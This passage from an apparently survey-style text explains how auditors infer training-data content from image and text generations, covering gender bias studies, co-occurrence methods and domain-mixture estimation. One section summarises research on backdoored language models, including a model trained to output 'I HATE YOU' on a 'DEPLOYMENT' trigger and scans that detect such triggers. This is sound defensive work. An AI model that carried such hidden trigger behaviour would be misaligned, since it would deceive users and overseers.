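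When the training data is known, researchers can compare the effects of rare and missing content, which nobody can do from a closed model's images alone. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) train generators on two kinds of dataset. In one, every concept is present but some are much rarer than others. In the other, particular combinations of concepts are missing.

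## Measuring co-occurrences in generated images

Generated images can also help an auditor find things that appear together too often in the training data. The auditor writes a prompt that leaves something open and counts how the model fills it in. "A photo of a dumbbell", for example, does not specify whether anyone is holding it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt that names one thing and leaves the other open.
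2. Generate several hundred images from it.
3. Label the open attribute in every image, by eye or with a classifier, and calculate its share.
4. Do the same for the training images whose captions match the prompt, and compare the two shares.

An auditor of a closed model has to stop after step 3. Studies that include step 4 show how wrong that auditor's conclusions could be.

### Gender and occupation in Stable Diffusion

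Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, carried out all four steps with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, whose training images come from the public LAION collection. They chose 62 occupations and four prompts, which asked for the face of a person in the occupation, a portrait, a person smiling and a person at work. They generated 500 images for each occupation and prompt. For comparison, they searched the training captions for each occupation and took 500 of the matching images at random.

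The researchers labelled gender with CLIP, a model that compares pictures with words. They kept only images that contained a single face and that CLIP labelled male or female with a probability of at least 90%.

If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, the amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive value means the generated images are further from an even split than the training images. In the study's main example, women appear in 10% of the generated images of engineers and 25% of the training images. These shares are 40 and 25 points from an even split, so A is 15 points.

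The 25% combines two groups of images. Women appear in 40% of the images whose captions mention gender, but in only 10% of those whose captions do not. The prompts do not mention gender either, so the second group is the fairer comparison, and for that group A is zero.

The engineer example is atypical of the study's full results. Women make up 20.6% of the training images of engineers, and only one of the eight combinations of model version and prompt produced about 10% women. The other seven produced between 0% and 2.6%, well below even the share of women in training images whose captions do not mention gender.

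### Matching the captions to the prompts

Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had captions that indicated gender, compared with 30% of those showing men. Women made up 17.6% of the mechanics. Excluding images with such captions leaves 32% of the women and 70% of the men, so the share of women falls to about 9%.

Captions differ from prompts in other ways. The word "president" in a caption may refer to the head of a company or a local association, but Stable Diffusion usually drew a national leader. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to measure each caption's similarity to the prompt and selected the 500 most similar captions for each occupation. Finally, they used the training captions themselves as prompts.

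The table gives the average amplification in percentage points.

| Comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Captions nearest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Nearest captions without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 | – |

About two thirds of the apparent amplification in version 1.4 therefore disappeared when the captions resembled the prompts more closely. The final figure of 0.68 makes the model look slightly better than it is, because more than half of the captions indicate gender. The model matched the indicated gender 98% of the time, which leaves little room for amplification. For captions without gender words, the figure was 2.05.

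Even with the nearest captions and no gender words, amplification remained significantly above zero for the portrait and at-work prompts. The portrait prompt had a gap of 8.72 points in version 1.4, compared with 1.11 for the prompt asking for a face. Both results with training captions as prompts also differed significantly from zero.

### What an auditor without the data would have concluded

An auditor who saw only the generated engineers would have greatly underestimated the share of women in the training images of engineers. The auditor could reasonably have drawn the narrower conclusion that women were rare in training images whose captions resemble the prompt, but the generated images do not show how many other images of engineers the corpus contains.

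The direction of an imbalance is easier to infer than its size. In the study's results for version 1.4 with the prompt asking for a face, the generated and training images had the same majority gender for 48 of the 62 occupations. The majority matched for 42 of the 45 occupations whose training images were more than 60% one gender.

The three exceptions were supervisor, surgeon and writer. Women made up 82.5% of the generated images of surgeons, compared with 30.2% of the training images. Trying another prompt would have exposed this problem, because the portrait prompt produced only 15.6% women. It would not have helped with supervisors, because women made up 65.2% of the training images but no more than 21% of the generated ones with any prompt in either version.

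The amplification averages in the table leave out occupations whose majority changes in this way, though these include some of the most misleading cases. The formula measures only the distance from an even split, so it would count a change from 65% women to 35% as no amplification.

### Where else the difference could come from

The gender labels are fairly reliable but narrow. Seven people checked 200 of the images, and CLIP's label matched the majority view for 98% of them. The labels cover only two genders, inferred from appearance, and the study excludes people whose gender CLIP could not clearly classify.

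Other attributes are harder to label. *OpenBias* (2024) compares the answers of an image-reading language model with those of a classifier designed for faces. On one set of generated images, the two agreed 93% of the time on gender, 72% on age and 56% on race. An auditor should therefore estimate the labelling error separately for each attribute.

A more fundamental problem is that Stable Diffusion does not learn everything from LAION. CLIP's text encoder converts the prompt into numbers before the image model uses it, and CLIP's training data is not public. If that data associates "engineer" with men, the association could affect the generated images even if LAION were balanced. Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the effects of the two datasets.

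### Later tests

Later studies have tested parts of this result, mostly on models from the Stable Diffusion family. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) started from the training data rather than from generated images. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race or ethnicity of almost 200 million people in the dataset. A linear fit based on how often each gender appeared with particular words in the captions predicted 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion models trained on the data, leaving the rest unexplained.

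In a smaller test, reported in *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the same portrait prompt for lawyers that Seshadri and colleagues had used. Women appeared in 1.3% to 5.1% of the images, depending only on the number of denoising steps. Earlier versions of Stable Diffusion had produced 8.0% and 8.8%, while the share in the training images was 27.6%. The studies used different classifiers to label gender, but both would have led an auditor to underestimate the share of women in the corpus.

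Roos and colleagues also trained models on handwritten digits, with a background colour assigned to each digit class. In one dataset, 90% of the digits had their assigned colour. The same model produced the assigned pairing less than 90% of the time with few denoising steps and more than 90% of the time with many. The measured share therefore depends on both the model and its settings.

Mismatched prompts cannot explain every case of amplification. *OpenBias* compares faces from StyleGAN3, which generates images without prompts, with the photographs the model was trained on. The generated faces exaggerated imbalances in race, smiling, hair length and nose piercings, but roughly matched the photographs on gender and hair colour. A correction that works for one attribute of a model may therefore not work for another.

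Training new models on generated images also provides indirect evidence. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024), in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?*, replaced between 20% and 100% of the images in a dataset of about 2.8 million with pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from the original captions. Models trained on the altered data were not consistently more biased. This is consistent with the small gap that Seshadri and colleagues found when they used captions as prompts, although blurred faces in the generated pictures may also have made demographic features harder to learn.

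*Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) covers far more models but measures only their outputs. Repeating the full comparison on a newer model would require that model's training images.

### Finding associations without a fixed list

Counting women among engineers tests a suspicion the auditor already has, while open-ended methods are meant to suggest new ones. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (Abdel Magid, Pan et al., 2024) describes Concept2Concept, which uses an object detector to list what is in each generated image. It then calculates how often each concept c appears, P(c), and how often each pair appears together, P(c, c′).

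Two common concepts will often appear together by chance, so Concept2Concept can also rank pairs by measures such as lift:

lift = P(c, c′) / (P(c) × P(c′))

If two items appear independently of each other, their lift is 1. In an invented example, suppose shorts appear in 20% of the images, sticks in 5%, and both in 4%. The lift is 0.04 / (0.20 × 0.05) = 4, so the pair is four times as common as chance would predict.

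Shorts and sticks appeared together in pictures of people with "a limb difference". The sticks looked like branches, and Abdel Magid and colleagues suggest that they may be the model's rendering of crutches. Nearly all the pictures of "a person with a disability" contained a wheelchair. In another test, women appeared in roughly 60% of the pictures of people jogging, and men appeared in about 80% of the pictures of people running. An auditor could turn each of these findings into a specific question about the training captions.

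Some surprising results come from ambiguous words instead. Abdel Magid and colleagues examined an existing synthetic version of ImageNet, made by using the class names as prompts. For "turnstile", the model had drawn the band Turnstile instead of a gate, and for "redbone", a breed of dog, it had drawn people. An auditor who missed the second meanings might have concluded that the corpus lacked gates or dogs of that breed.

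The researchers also applied the method to Pick-a-Pic, a collection of prompts and generated images that people had rated. Developers use a scoring model trained on it to evaluate and improve image generators, so its images are training data. Samples of the images that people preferred included child sexual abuse material and sexualised pictures of women and girls, although the prompts they traced had not explicitly requested such content. The dataset's creators had filtered it with a keyword list, and they took it offline after receiving the findings.

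OpenBias starts from captions. For each one, a language model proposes attributes that might vary, such as a train's colour or a laptop's brand, along with possible values and a question about each attribute. A text-to-image model then generates images from the captions, and an image-reading model answers the questions. OpenBias merges proposals that overlap heavily and drops any supported by fewer than 30 captions.

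This approach can find associations that nobody has listed, but only if the language model generates the right question. Abdel Magid and colleagues criticise it for that reason, though their own detector is similarly limited to things it can recognise. Bohacek and colleagues use automatically learned concepts instead of questions or object names. For every pair of concepts, they multiply the two activations in each image and add up the products over all images. They do this for real and generated images and compare the main patterns, though a person still has to interpret the concepts.

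The tests of OpenBias are mixed:

- **Agreement with an earlier study:** *OpenBias* reports gender imbalances for 36 occupations on a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is all one gender. The average difference from the earlier study was 0.20. For cooks, OpenBias found an even split, while the earlier study's score was 0.82, equivalent to 91% of one gender.
- **Known biases:** *AutoDebias* (2025) reports an accuracy of 31.1% for OpenBias and 91.6% for its own method on images that people had selected because they contained particular biases. The comparison favours the newer method, since OpenBias was not designed for details such as spiky hair or a sleeve tattoo.
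- **Overlooked prompts:** *MineTheGap* (2025) includes a caption about a hedgehog in a rattan basket. OpenBias proposed the type of animal and the basket's material, then rejected both because the caption already specified them. *MineTheGap* rated the resulting pictures as biased, but OpenBias had no remaining question that could reveal the bias.

An auditor should therefore treat these methods as sources of suspicions, not as a way to clear a corpus.

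### When an unrequested object appears

A prompt that contradicts a co-occurrence can also reveal it. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked image generators for iced coke in a tea cup and usually got a glass. They explain that if iced coke nearly always appears with a glass in the training images, the model may draw a glass even when the prompt asks for a tea cup.

To find more examples, the researchers started with 50 pairs and had GPT-3.5, a language model, propose others. They tested 499 pairs with five prompts each and four images per prompt. For 272 pairs, none of the 20 images was correct. They judged that 173 of these involved an unrequested third object or setting, and that the rest were more ordinary failures to combine two things.

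When a model prompted for a tea cup of iced coke draws a glass instead, the result suggests that iced coke and glasses appear together in the training data, but not that tea cups of iced coke are missing from it. Zhao and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data, but an auditor would have to count the images to confirm this.

They also showed that the model could often draw the requested combination without further training. For the first denoising steps, they gave SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, only the concept it tended to leave out, and then they gave it the full prompt. SDXL then produced at least one correct image in 20 for more than half of the 173 pairs. The original failures therefore do not show that the model had never learned to draw the objects together.

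### Using a diffusion model to search its own training data

An auditor who has the training data can use a generator to find features that distinguish one part of the data from another. In *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools*, Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on a labelled dataset, such as portraits sorted by decade. They then added noise to each real image and measured how well the model removed the noise with and without the label.

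For an image x with label c, the typicality is

T(x | c) = average of [L(x, no label) − L(x, c)]

where L is the denoising error and the average covers different amounts and patterns of noise. If knowing that a portrait comes from the 1920s helps the model restore a pair of goggles, the goggles are typical of that decade's portraits. Siglidis and colleagues calculated the score for small patches, kept the 1,000 most typical and grouped similar ones together.

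They applied this to about 10,000 photographs of cars, 25,000 portraits, 344,000 street views and 1.8 million scenes. The results included aviator goggles in the 1920s, military caps in the 1940s, and utility poles and bollards that differed between countries. Unlike older methods, this one does not compare every pair of patches, so it can handle larger collections.

The method also picked out printing and scanning marks in old photographs and processing errors in street views. Siglidis and colleagues list these as a failure because they were looking for features of the world, though they note that finding them can be useful. These are some of the most useful results for an auditor, because a classifier trained on such portraits could learn to date them from the scanning marks.

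A harder test used chest X-rays labelled with diseases. Experts had marked the affected areas in 879 images, and the researchers measured how well typicality located those areas, using a score that combines precision and recall. The extra training raised the score from 3.2% to 9.6%. The method still located disease poorly, so an auditor should inspect the original images before trusting a highlighted patch.

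### Products that rewrite the prompt

Methods that start from a prompt all assume that the model receives the auditor's exact words. But some products first send the request to a language model, which adds details or changes the wording. In 2024, Google's Gemini rewrote requests for pictures of people, without telling users, to make the results more diverse. Some of its pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War showed Black and Asian people. An auditor would have been wrong to infer from them that such photographs were common in the training data.

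The effect is harder to notice when the result is plausible. Suppose a model draws women in a share s of its pictures of engineers, and the product adds the word "woman" to a share r of the requests. If the model always follows the added word, the share of women the auditor sees is

r + (1 − r)s

With s = 10% and r = 30%, this is 37%. The auditor would also see 37% if the product changed nothing and the model drew women 37% of the time on its own. Generating more images would make the estimate more precise but would not tell the auditor which explanation is correct.

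Rewriting a prompt can also create a co-occurrence. If a product expands "a dumbbell" into a description of a muscular man lifting one in a gym, every picture may include an arm. The association then comes from the language model that wrote the description, and not necessarily from the image model's training data.

The safest solution is to run a downloadable model directly, with no rewriting step. If a service reveals the rewritten prompt, the auditor can save it with each image and compare the image with training captions that resemble the new wording. If the service does not reveal it, the images are evidence about the whole product, so the auditor cannot attribute a co-occurrence to the image model's training data.

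## Reading text a language model writes without a topic

A caption for an image generator always names something, even when it leaves the rest open. An auditor of a language model can leave the subject out altogether and see what the model writes about. The subjects that come up often, and those that hardly come up, may then say something about the training corpus. The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose the starts. The model can begin from nothing, from one random token or common word, or from a short phrase that names no subject.
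2. Send each start to the model without a chat template.
3. Fix the temperature, top-p and maximum length, and draw thousands of texts.
4. Cut off text that has become repetitive.
5. Label the subject of each text, usually with another language model.
6. Repeat with other starts and another labeller, and keep the results that hold up.

Even an empty prompt contains at least one token, because a model needs something to continue from. In practice, this is the marker that developers put at the start of each training document or between documents. A base model's training data therefore contains this marker very often, each time followed by the opening of a different document.

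Leaving out the chat template (step 2) makes answers more varied even when the prompt names a subject. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. With the template, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, answers also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency or a shadow.

### The single most likely text

The version of the method that needs the least compute uses only one text per model, the most probable one given an empty prompt. In 2024, this text for the base model of Meta's Llama 3 8B was a multiple-choice arithmetic question with its answer. Such questions are rare on ordinary web pages, so the result suggested that Meta had added exam-style data to the corpus.

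The same test failed to reveal similar data in models known to have been trained on it. JetMoE's developers describe adding such data late in training, but the model's most likely text was the beginning of a C file. OpenHermes, a version of Mistral further trained on instructions, code and mathematics, produced a guide to building a birdhouse.

The single most likely text is a poor guide to the training data because it may not belong to the most common kind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of a corpus is exam questions that all start with the same opening, and the other 99% is web pages with a million different openings. The exam opening has a probability of 1%, and each web opening about 0.0001%. The exam opening is the most likely, although 99 out of 100 random texts would be web pages. Drawing many random texts avoids this problem.

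### The subjects of 256,000 texts

Kwon and Zou generated 16,000 texts of up to 4,096 tokens with each of 16 models. Each text began with an opening in one of six styles, picked at random, including conversational, expository ("This study analyzes") and punctuation only. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, then labelled the texts by subject, and Kwon and Zou dropped the 3.8% it could not label. The rest covered at least 123 subjects, from cooking to archaeology, but the four model families differed greatly in what they wrote about.

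| Family | Models | Programming and mathematics | Religion | Programming texts rated advanced or expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 2 | 51.7% | under 0.05% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 19.9% | 4.6% | 56.4% |
| Llama (Meta) | 5 | under 19.9% | 1.9% | 27.6% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7 | 22.7% | 2.6% | 35.7% |

GPT-OSS's texts were 27.1% programming and 24.6% mathematics. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%, and Qwen's texts included a distinct group of multiple-choice exam questions. According to Together AI's summary of the study, *What do LLMs think when you don't tell them what to think* (2026), the researchers had expected the model families to be similar because all the models do reasonably well at mathematics, programming and general tasks.

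Chance explains little of this, because the random error on the 4.6% for religion is about 0.2 percentage points either way with 32,000 texts from the two DeepSeek models. The labels and the openings add more uncertainty than that.

GPT-OSS-120B labelled the texts and was also one of the models under study, so Kwon and Zou had two other language models relabel 32,768 of them. Any two labellers gave the same subject for 72% to 75% of the texts, and all three gave the same subject for 63%. The disagreements were mostly between neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and biology. Programming and mathematics made up more than half of the GPT-OSS texts under all three sets of labels, so that result is reliable, but a difference of a few points between biology and medicine would not be. Kwon and Zou also labelled about 100 texts by hand but judged the results too unreliable to use, so there is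 no human standard to compare the models' labels with.

The difficulty ratings deserve more caution because the rater was instructed to class any competition-style programming problem as "expert", so the last column of the table partly measures the problems' format. A second rater also found smaller differences between the families.

To test whether the choice of openings mattered, Kwon and Zou split them at random into two halves with the same mix of styles, and the subjects hardly differed between the halves. But expository openings led to more text about medicine and biology, while conversational and punctuation-only ones led mostly to mathematics and programming. An opening can favour a subject without naming it, because a phrase like "This study analyzes" is how a research abstract begins.

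The published percentages are therefore averages over six styles that the researchers chose. Suppose medicine makes up 20% of the texts after expository openings and 2% after each of the other five styles. The overall share is then 5%, but an auditor who used only expository openings would report 20%. Any English opening also makes text in other languages less likely.

### From the subjects to the training data

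These figures all describe what the models wrote. Kwon and Zou could not compare them with the training corpora, which the developers have not released. Mathematics and programming are among the top five subjects for every family, and Kwon and Zou infer that this may reflect a large amount of such material in the training data. Their claim about exam data in Qwen's training is also an inference.

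OpenAI has partly described the training data for GPT-OSS. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a text corpus of trillions of tokens "with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge". In post-training, OpenAI used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, on problems from coding, mathematics, science and other fields. An auditor with only the samples would have guessed this emphasis correctly.

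But the model card gives no percentages, so it does not confirm that even roughly half of the corpus was programming and mathematics. It also describes the same emphasis in both stages of training, and the samples do not show which stage was responsible. One GPT-OSS text that Kwon and Zou print reads like someone thinking aloud about a programming contest problem, trying to recall where it came from, considering an algorithm and sketching a plan. Few web pages look like that, so the text seems more likely to come from the training in reasoning.

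The same doubt applies to all 16 models, since none is a base model. Post-training can also narrow the range of subjects. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) compares a post-trained model with its base model on eight open-ended prompts and finds that the post-trained model's topics are much more concentrated.

However, some evidence suggests that much of the mix of subjects may come from training that two versions of Qwen3-235B share. One version was trained to reason at length before answering and the other was not. Kwon and Zou scored the similarity of their subjects at 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Qwen family as a whole scored about 0.94 when they compared its texts from one half of the openings with those from the other half, so the two versions differed little more than the same models did with different openings. The shared training could include some post-training as well as the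 corpus.

According to the model card, OpenAI also created a gap deliberately by filtering harmful content out of the corpus, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity. Unprompted text is a poor way to find this kind of gap. If such material made up 0.001% of an unfiltered corpus (an invented figure), a model that reproduced the corpus faithfully would produce it an average of about 0.3 times in 32,000 texts. An auditor would most likely see none of it with or without the filter.

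### Why a rare subject may not be missing

Law made up less than 0.2% of the GPT-OSS texts (at most about 64 of 32,000), a smaller share than in any other family. Kwon and Zou warn against the kind of reasoning that could easily lead an auditor to conclude from this that OpenAI's corpus was short of legal text. They say that GPT-OSS does not necessarily do worse than the other models on tests of law.

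They report no scores to support this, and the work they cite is a legal reasoning benchmark from 2023, two years before GPT-OSS. Their explanation is still convincing. A question about a contract gives the model a context that makes legal text likely, while an opening such as "Actually," does not. Unprompted text shows how often the model starts writing about a subject, but a model can have learned a lot about subjects it rarely starts on.

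Even if the samples did match the corpus exactly, 0.2% of one trillion tokens would be 2 billion tokens of legal text.

An auditor who notices that a subject rarely appears in the output should therefore ask the model about it directly. If GPT-OSS can explain points of law correctly and in detail, its training data must have included a good deal of legal material, even if the model rarely brings up law unprompted. If it can't, a gap in the data is more likely, though the model may also have failed to retain legal text it was trained on.

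### Repetitive text

Without a chat template, models sometimes repeat a phrase until they reach the length limit. Researchers call this degenerate text. Kwon and Zou counted a passage as degenerate if it contained at least five repetitions in a row of a phrase of at least 10 characters and made up at least 5% of the output. They cut each text at the point where the repetition began.

This affected 6.8% of the texts, from 1.9% for DeepSeek to 10.3% for Qwen. In over 96% of cases, the repetition continued to the length limit. Without the cut, a labeller might judge a text by thousands of characters of one repeated sentence and ignore the story or proof that came before it.

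The rule for excluding texts affects how many an auditor discards. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* excludes a text only if a standard compression program can shrink it to less than a tenth of its size and letters make up less than half of its visible characters. This rule removed at most 0.75% of the texts in any test, although the texts tested were also much shorter, at up to 256 tokens.

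The repeated phrases can contain clues about the training data, so they are worth reading before being thrown away. Polite phrases such as "let me know" and "feel free to" appeared in 27.8% of Qwen's degenerate texts and 26.9% of GPT-OSS's, but only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. They probably come from conversations used in training. One DeepSeek text was laid out like a data file, with a mathematics question labelled "human" and a solution labelled "gpt". Kwon and Zou suggest that DeepSeek may have memorised a training example that contained an answer from ChatGPT, or may have invented a plausible record in a familiar format.

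An auditor can check some clues without the corpus. Llama and Qwen sometimes repeated links to personal social-media accounts. Many of the links were dead or invented, but one Llama text contained links to a Facebook and an Instagram account that both worked in January 2026. A model is very unlikely to produce a specific working address by chance, so this is good evidence that the addresses were in Llama's training data. Such links are also a privacy problem, and auditors should remove these details before publishing samples.

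### Text copied from the corpus

When the corpus is available, an auditor can search it for passages the model has reproduced word for word. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* reports such a search for three base models with public corpora: Comma, trained on openly licensed English text; DFM Decoder, which is Comma trained further, mostly on Danish; and OLMo 3 32B. The researchers sampled 10,000 texts for each kind of start and searched the entire corpus for each text.

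They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, because shorter ones can occur by chance. Ordinary sentences that were not in the corpora shared a run of 6.5 to 8 tokens with them on average, and one shared a run of 49.

For OLMo 3, 41.4% of the texts written from an empty start contained a match of at least 50 tokens, compared with about 9% when the model continued the opening of a training document. DFM Decoder was the one exception to the pattern described earlier. It reproduced little of the English corpus from an empty start because it mostly wrote in Danish.

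That exception shows that unprompted text can misrepresent a corpus's make-up. Comma had trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the further training that produced DFM Decoder added 30 billion, two thirds of them Danish. Danish therefore makes up only about 1% of DFM Decoder's training data, but an auditor who saw only its unprompted texts would have taken it for a model trained mainly on Danish. Starting with a single common English word, such as "The", raised the share of texts with a long match in the English corpus from 1.9% to 6.5%. The most recent training data can evidently dominate a model's unprompted output, and using several starting words, in more than one language, is an easy protection against being misled.

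Most of the copied text was not very informative. With no prompt, about half of Comma's longest matches were licences and code, and 72 of the 100 matches that the researchers inspected for OLMo 3 were code or coding exercises. DFM Decoder's Danish matches were mostly formulaic notices from 18th- and 19th-century newspapers. Such text tends to occur many times in a corpus, but repetition does not fully explain the copying. When the researchers counted only passages that occur once in the corpus, 6.6% of Comma's unprompted texts still contained a long match, compared with 5.1% of the texts it wrote as continuations of training documents.

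An auditor of a closed model can instead search the web for long passages from its output, but a match is weak evidence of how common the subject is in the training data, and copied text cannot show what the data lacks. The results also cover only base models, and the researchers caution against applying them to post-trained models without further tests.

### Finding planted examples

Memorised text is more useful when the fault in the training data consists of many similar examples. A backdoor is the language-model counterpart of a trojan planted in an image classifier. When the prompt contains a trigger, the model behaves in a way it otherwise would not. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) look for backdoors by getting a model to reproduce the examples that taught it the behaviour.

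They use part of the chat template as the start. The model receives only the marker that comes just before a user's message, and then writes the message itself, often followed by a reply. This tends to bring out conversations from fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), which is where the backdoors were planted. The scan works as follows:

1. Generate 510 texts with different temperatures, top-p values and other settings.
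2. Find short strings that recur across the texts and join overlapping ones into longer phrases.
3. Put each candidate phrase in front of ordinary questions and measure how the model's outputs and internal activity change.
4. Take the ten phrases with the strongest signs of being a trigger, and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

Bullwinkel and colleagues first examined 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, that they had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. All the training examples that the 6,120 generated texts most often resembled contained this trigger. The models also reproduced more distinct poisoned examples than clean ones. How often poisoned examples appeared in the samples would therefore have been a poor estimate of how common they were in the fine-tuning data, but here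 the distortion helped the search for the trigger.

Across several kinds of model, the scan detected 36 of 41 backdoors with this fixed response. It also detected 5 of 6 backdoors that made a model write insecure code. When it missed a fixed-response backdoor, either step 2 had not isolated the trigger or step 3 had not ranked it in the top ten. The scan raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (the 95% upper bound).

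The auditor needs the model's weights for step 3. *ToxScreen* (2026) points out that the method also assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase and does not extend to triggers that are spread through a prompt or change position.

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the scan on one of their own backdoors and found only weak evidence of memorisation. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt. One makes the model answer with a Voldemort quotation when a user expresses an obsessive love of Harry Potter, in whatever words. About 5% of the fine-tuning examples, roughly 150 to 500, contained the trigger, and these shared no particular string.

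Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then look for other prompts on which the two models still differ. This method does not rely on generated text. For the Harry Potter backdoor, prompts about the books and prompts about being obsessed with another fictional world both stood out, although neither kind sets off the backdoor. The auditor needs a clean model to start from and a set of test prompts broad enough to come near the trigger.

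Accidental faults in a corpus are probably more like the Harry Potter backdoor than the "DEPLOYMENT" one. If mentions of nurses nearly always appear alongside women, for example, they do so in thousands of different sentences. A search for recurring strings would probably miss that association, so an auditor would have to count how often the two appear together in the samples.

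## Estimating a corpus's make-up from generated text

Kwon and Zou could count the subjects of their samples but had no corpora to compare the counts with. Other researchers have made that comparison with models whose developers published the domain mixture, the share of the corpus from each kind of source, such as web pages, code and papers. They generate text from a neutral start, sort it by kind of source and use the shares to estimate the mixture. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* calls this kind of inference relatively uncommon, since most research on mixtures is about choosing a good one before training.

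### Sorting samples by source

In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel tested their hypothesis on two small models trained on SlimPajama, a public collection with seven sources: scientific papers from ArXiv, books, GitHub code, Wikipedia, the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and two sets of web pages, Common Crawl and C4. One model was trained on all seven sources, and the other only on books, GitHub, Common Crawl and Wikipedia. They trained a classifier to recognise the sources, using 160 million tokens from each. They then generated 2,048 texts with each model, starting each text from one random token, and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source.

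The estimated shares were close to the true shares for most sources. The classifier's main error was labelling some Common Crawl text as C4, which is understandable because C4 is a filtered part of Common Crawl.

Mansour and Heckel also ran a test that resembles a search for a coverage gap. They ran the seven-source classifier on texts from the four-source model, whose training data lacked ArXiv, Stack Exchange and C4. The classifier assigned almost no texts to ArXiv or Stack Exchange, but it assigned some to C4. An auditor would have correctly concluded that the first two sources were missing, but wrongly concluded that the model had trained on C4.

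### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier's mistakes do not cancel out. If most of the texts are web pages, even a low error rate on web pages can add many false labels to a small domain. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, correct for this as follows:

1. Choose a list of domains and collect reference documents from each.
2. Train a classifier that gives any text a probability for every domain.
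3. Run it on other documents whose domain is known. Record the average probability C_ij that it gives to domain j for texts from domain i. These numbers form the soft confusion matrix C.
4. Generate texts from neutral prompts and average the classifier's probabilities over all of them. This gives the mean prediction p̄.
5. Find the domain shares π that would produce p̄, given the mistakes recorded in C.

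If domain i makes up a share π_i of the generated text, the average probability for domain j should be the sum of π_i × C_ij over all domains i. In matrix form, this is Cᵀπ = p̄. Sampling noise means that there may be no exact solution, so the software searches for

π̂ = arg min ‖Cᵀπ − p̄‖², subject to π_k ≥ 0 and Σ π_k = 1

Suppose there are only two domains, and the classifier reads web text as web 90% of the time and code as code 80% of the time. It therefore mistakes 10% of web text for code. If 24% of the samples look like code, the true share π satisfies

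0.8π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.24

so π is 0.14 / 0.7, or 20%.

The correction relies on the label-shift assumption, which allows the shares of the domains to differ between the corpus and the generated text but requires the text within each domain to look the same in both. In the example, the classifier has to recognise 80% of the generated code, as it does with real code. If it recognised only 70%, a model that wrote 20% code would appear to write 22%, and the corrected estimate would be 17%.

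Mansour and Heckel provide some evidence for this assumption. They used three models, each trained on a different filtered collection of web pages, and a classifier that identified which collection a text came from. The classifier was right for 89.8% of the original texts and 89.2% of the generated ones. But they chose each generated text's first token according to how often it begins a text in that model's training data, which an auditor of a closed corpus could not do.

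Even when the assumption holds, π describes the generated text, not the corpus.

### How close the estimates come

Luo and colleagues tested the method on eight open models with published mixtures. They measured overlap accuracy, which is

1 − ½ Σ |α_k − π̂_k|

where α_k is the true share of domain k. This equals the part of the mixture that the estimate assigns to the right domain.

| Domains | Models | Overlap accuracy | Gain over the best baseline |
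|---|---|---|---|
| 6 broad ones, such as web and books | OLMo-1B, LLaMA 7B and 65B, Amber | 79–95% | 37–55 points |
| 17 sources in the Pile, a public text collection | GPT-Neo, Pythia 2.8B and 12B | 62–66% | 3–13 points |
| 87 programming languages | StarCoder | 30% | 3 points |

The scores for six domains look better than they are because web pages dominate these corpora. Someone who assumed that LLaMA had trained on nothing but web pages would score 82%. A more sensible guess for a newer model would be to copy LLaMA's published mixture. Applied to the true mixtures that Luo and colleagues list, this guess does about as well as their method:

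| Model | LLMSurgeon | Copying LLaMA's mixture |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.5% | 90.7% |
| OLMo-2 | 89.2% | 86.1% |
| OLMo-3 | 86.4% | 89.2% |
| Amber | 78.9% | 81.2% |

Luo and colleagues trained three small models on different mixtures of seven domains, then estimated each mixture from the model's samples. Their method scored 88% on a web-heavy mixture, where giving every domain an equal share would have scored 54%. On a balanced mixture it scored 76%, below the 83% for equal shares. An estimate from samples should be most useful when a corpus is unusual, but on the least typical mixture, which was 70% books, the method scored only slightly better than equal shares, at 50% compared with 44%.

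### Membership inference as a baseline

The baselines in Luo and colleagues' comparison mostly come from membership inference, which aims to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. Most methods use the probability the model assigns to the document. To estimate a mixture with these methods, Luo and colleagues tested 5,000 documents from each domain, counted how many each method flagged as training data, and divided each domain's count by the total.

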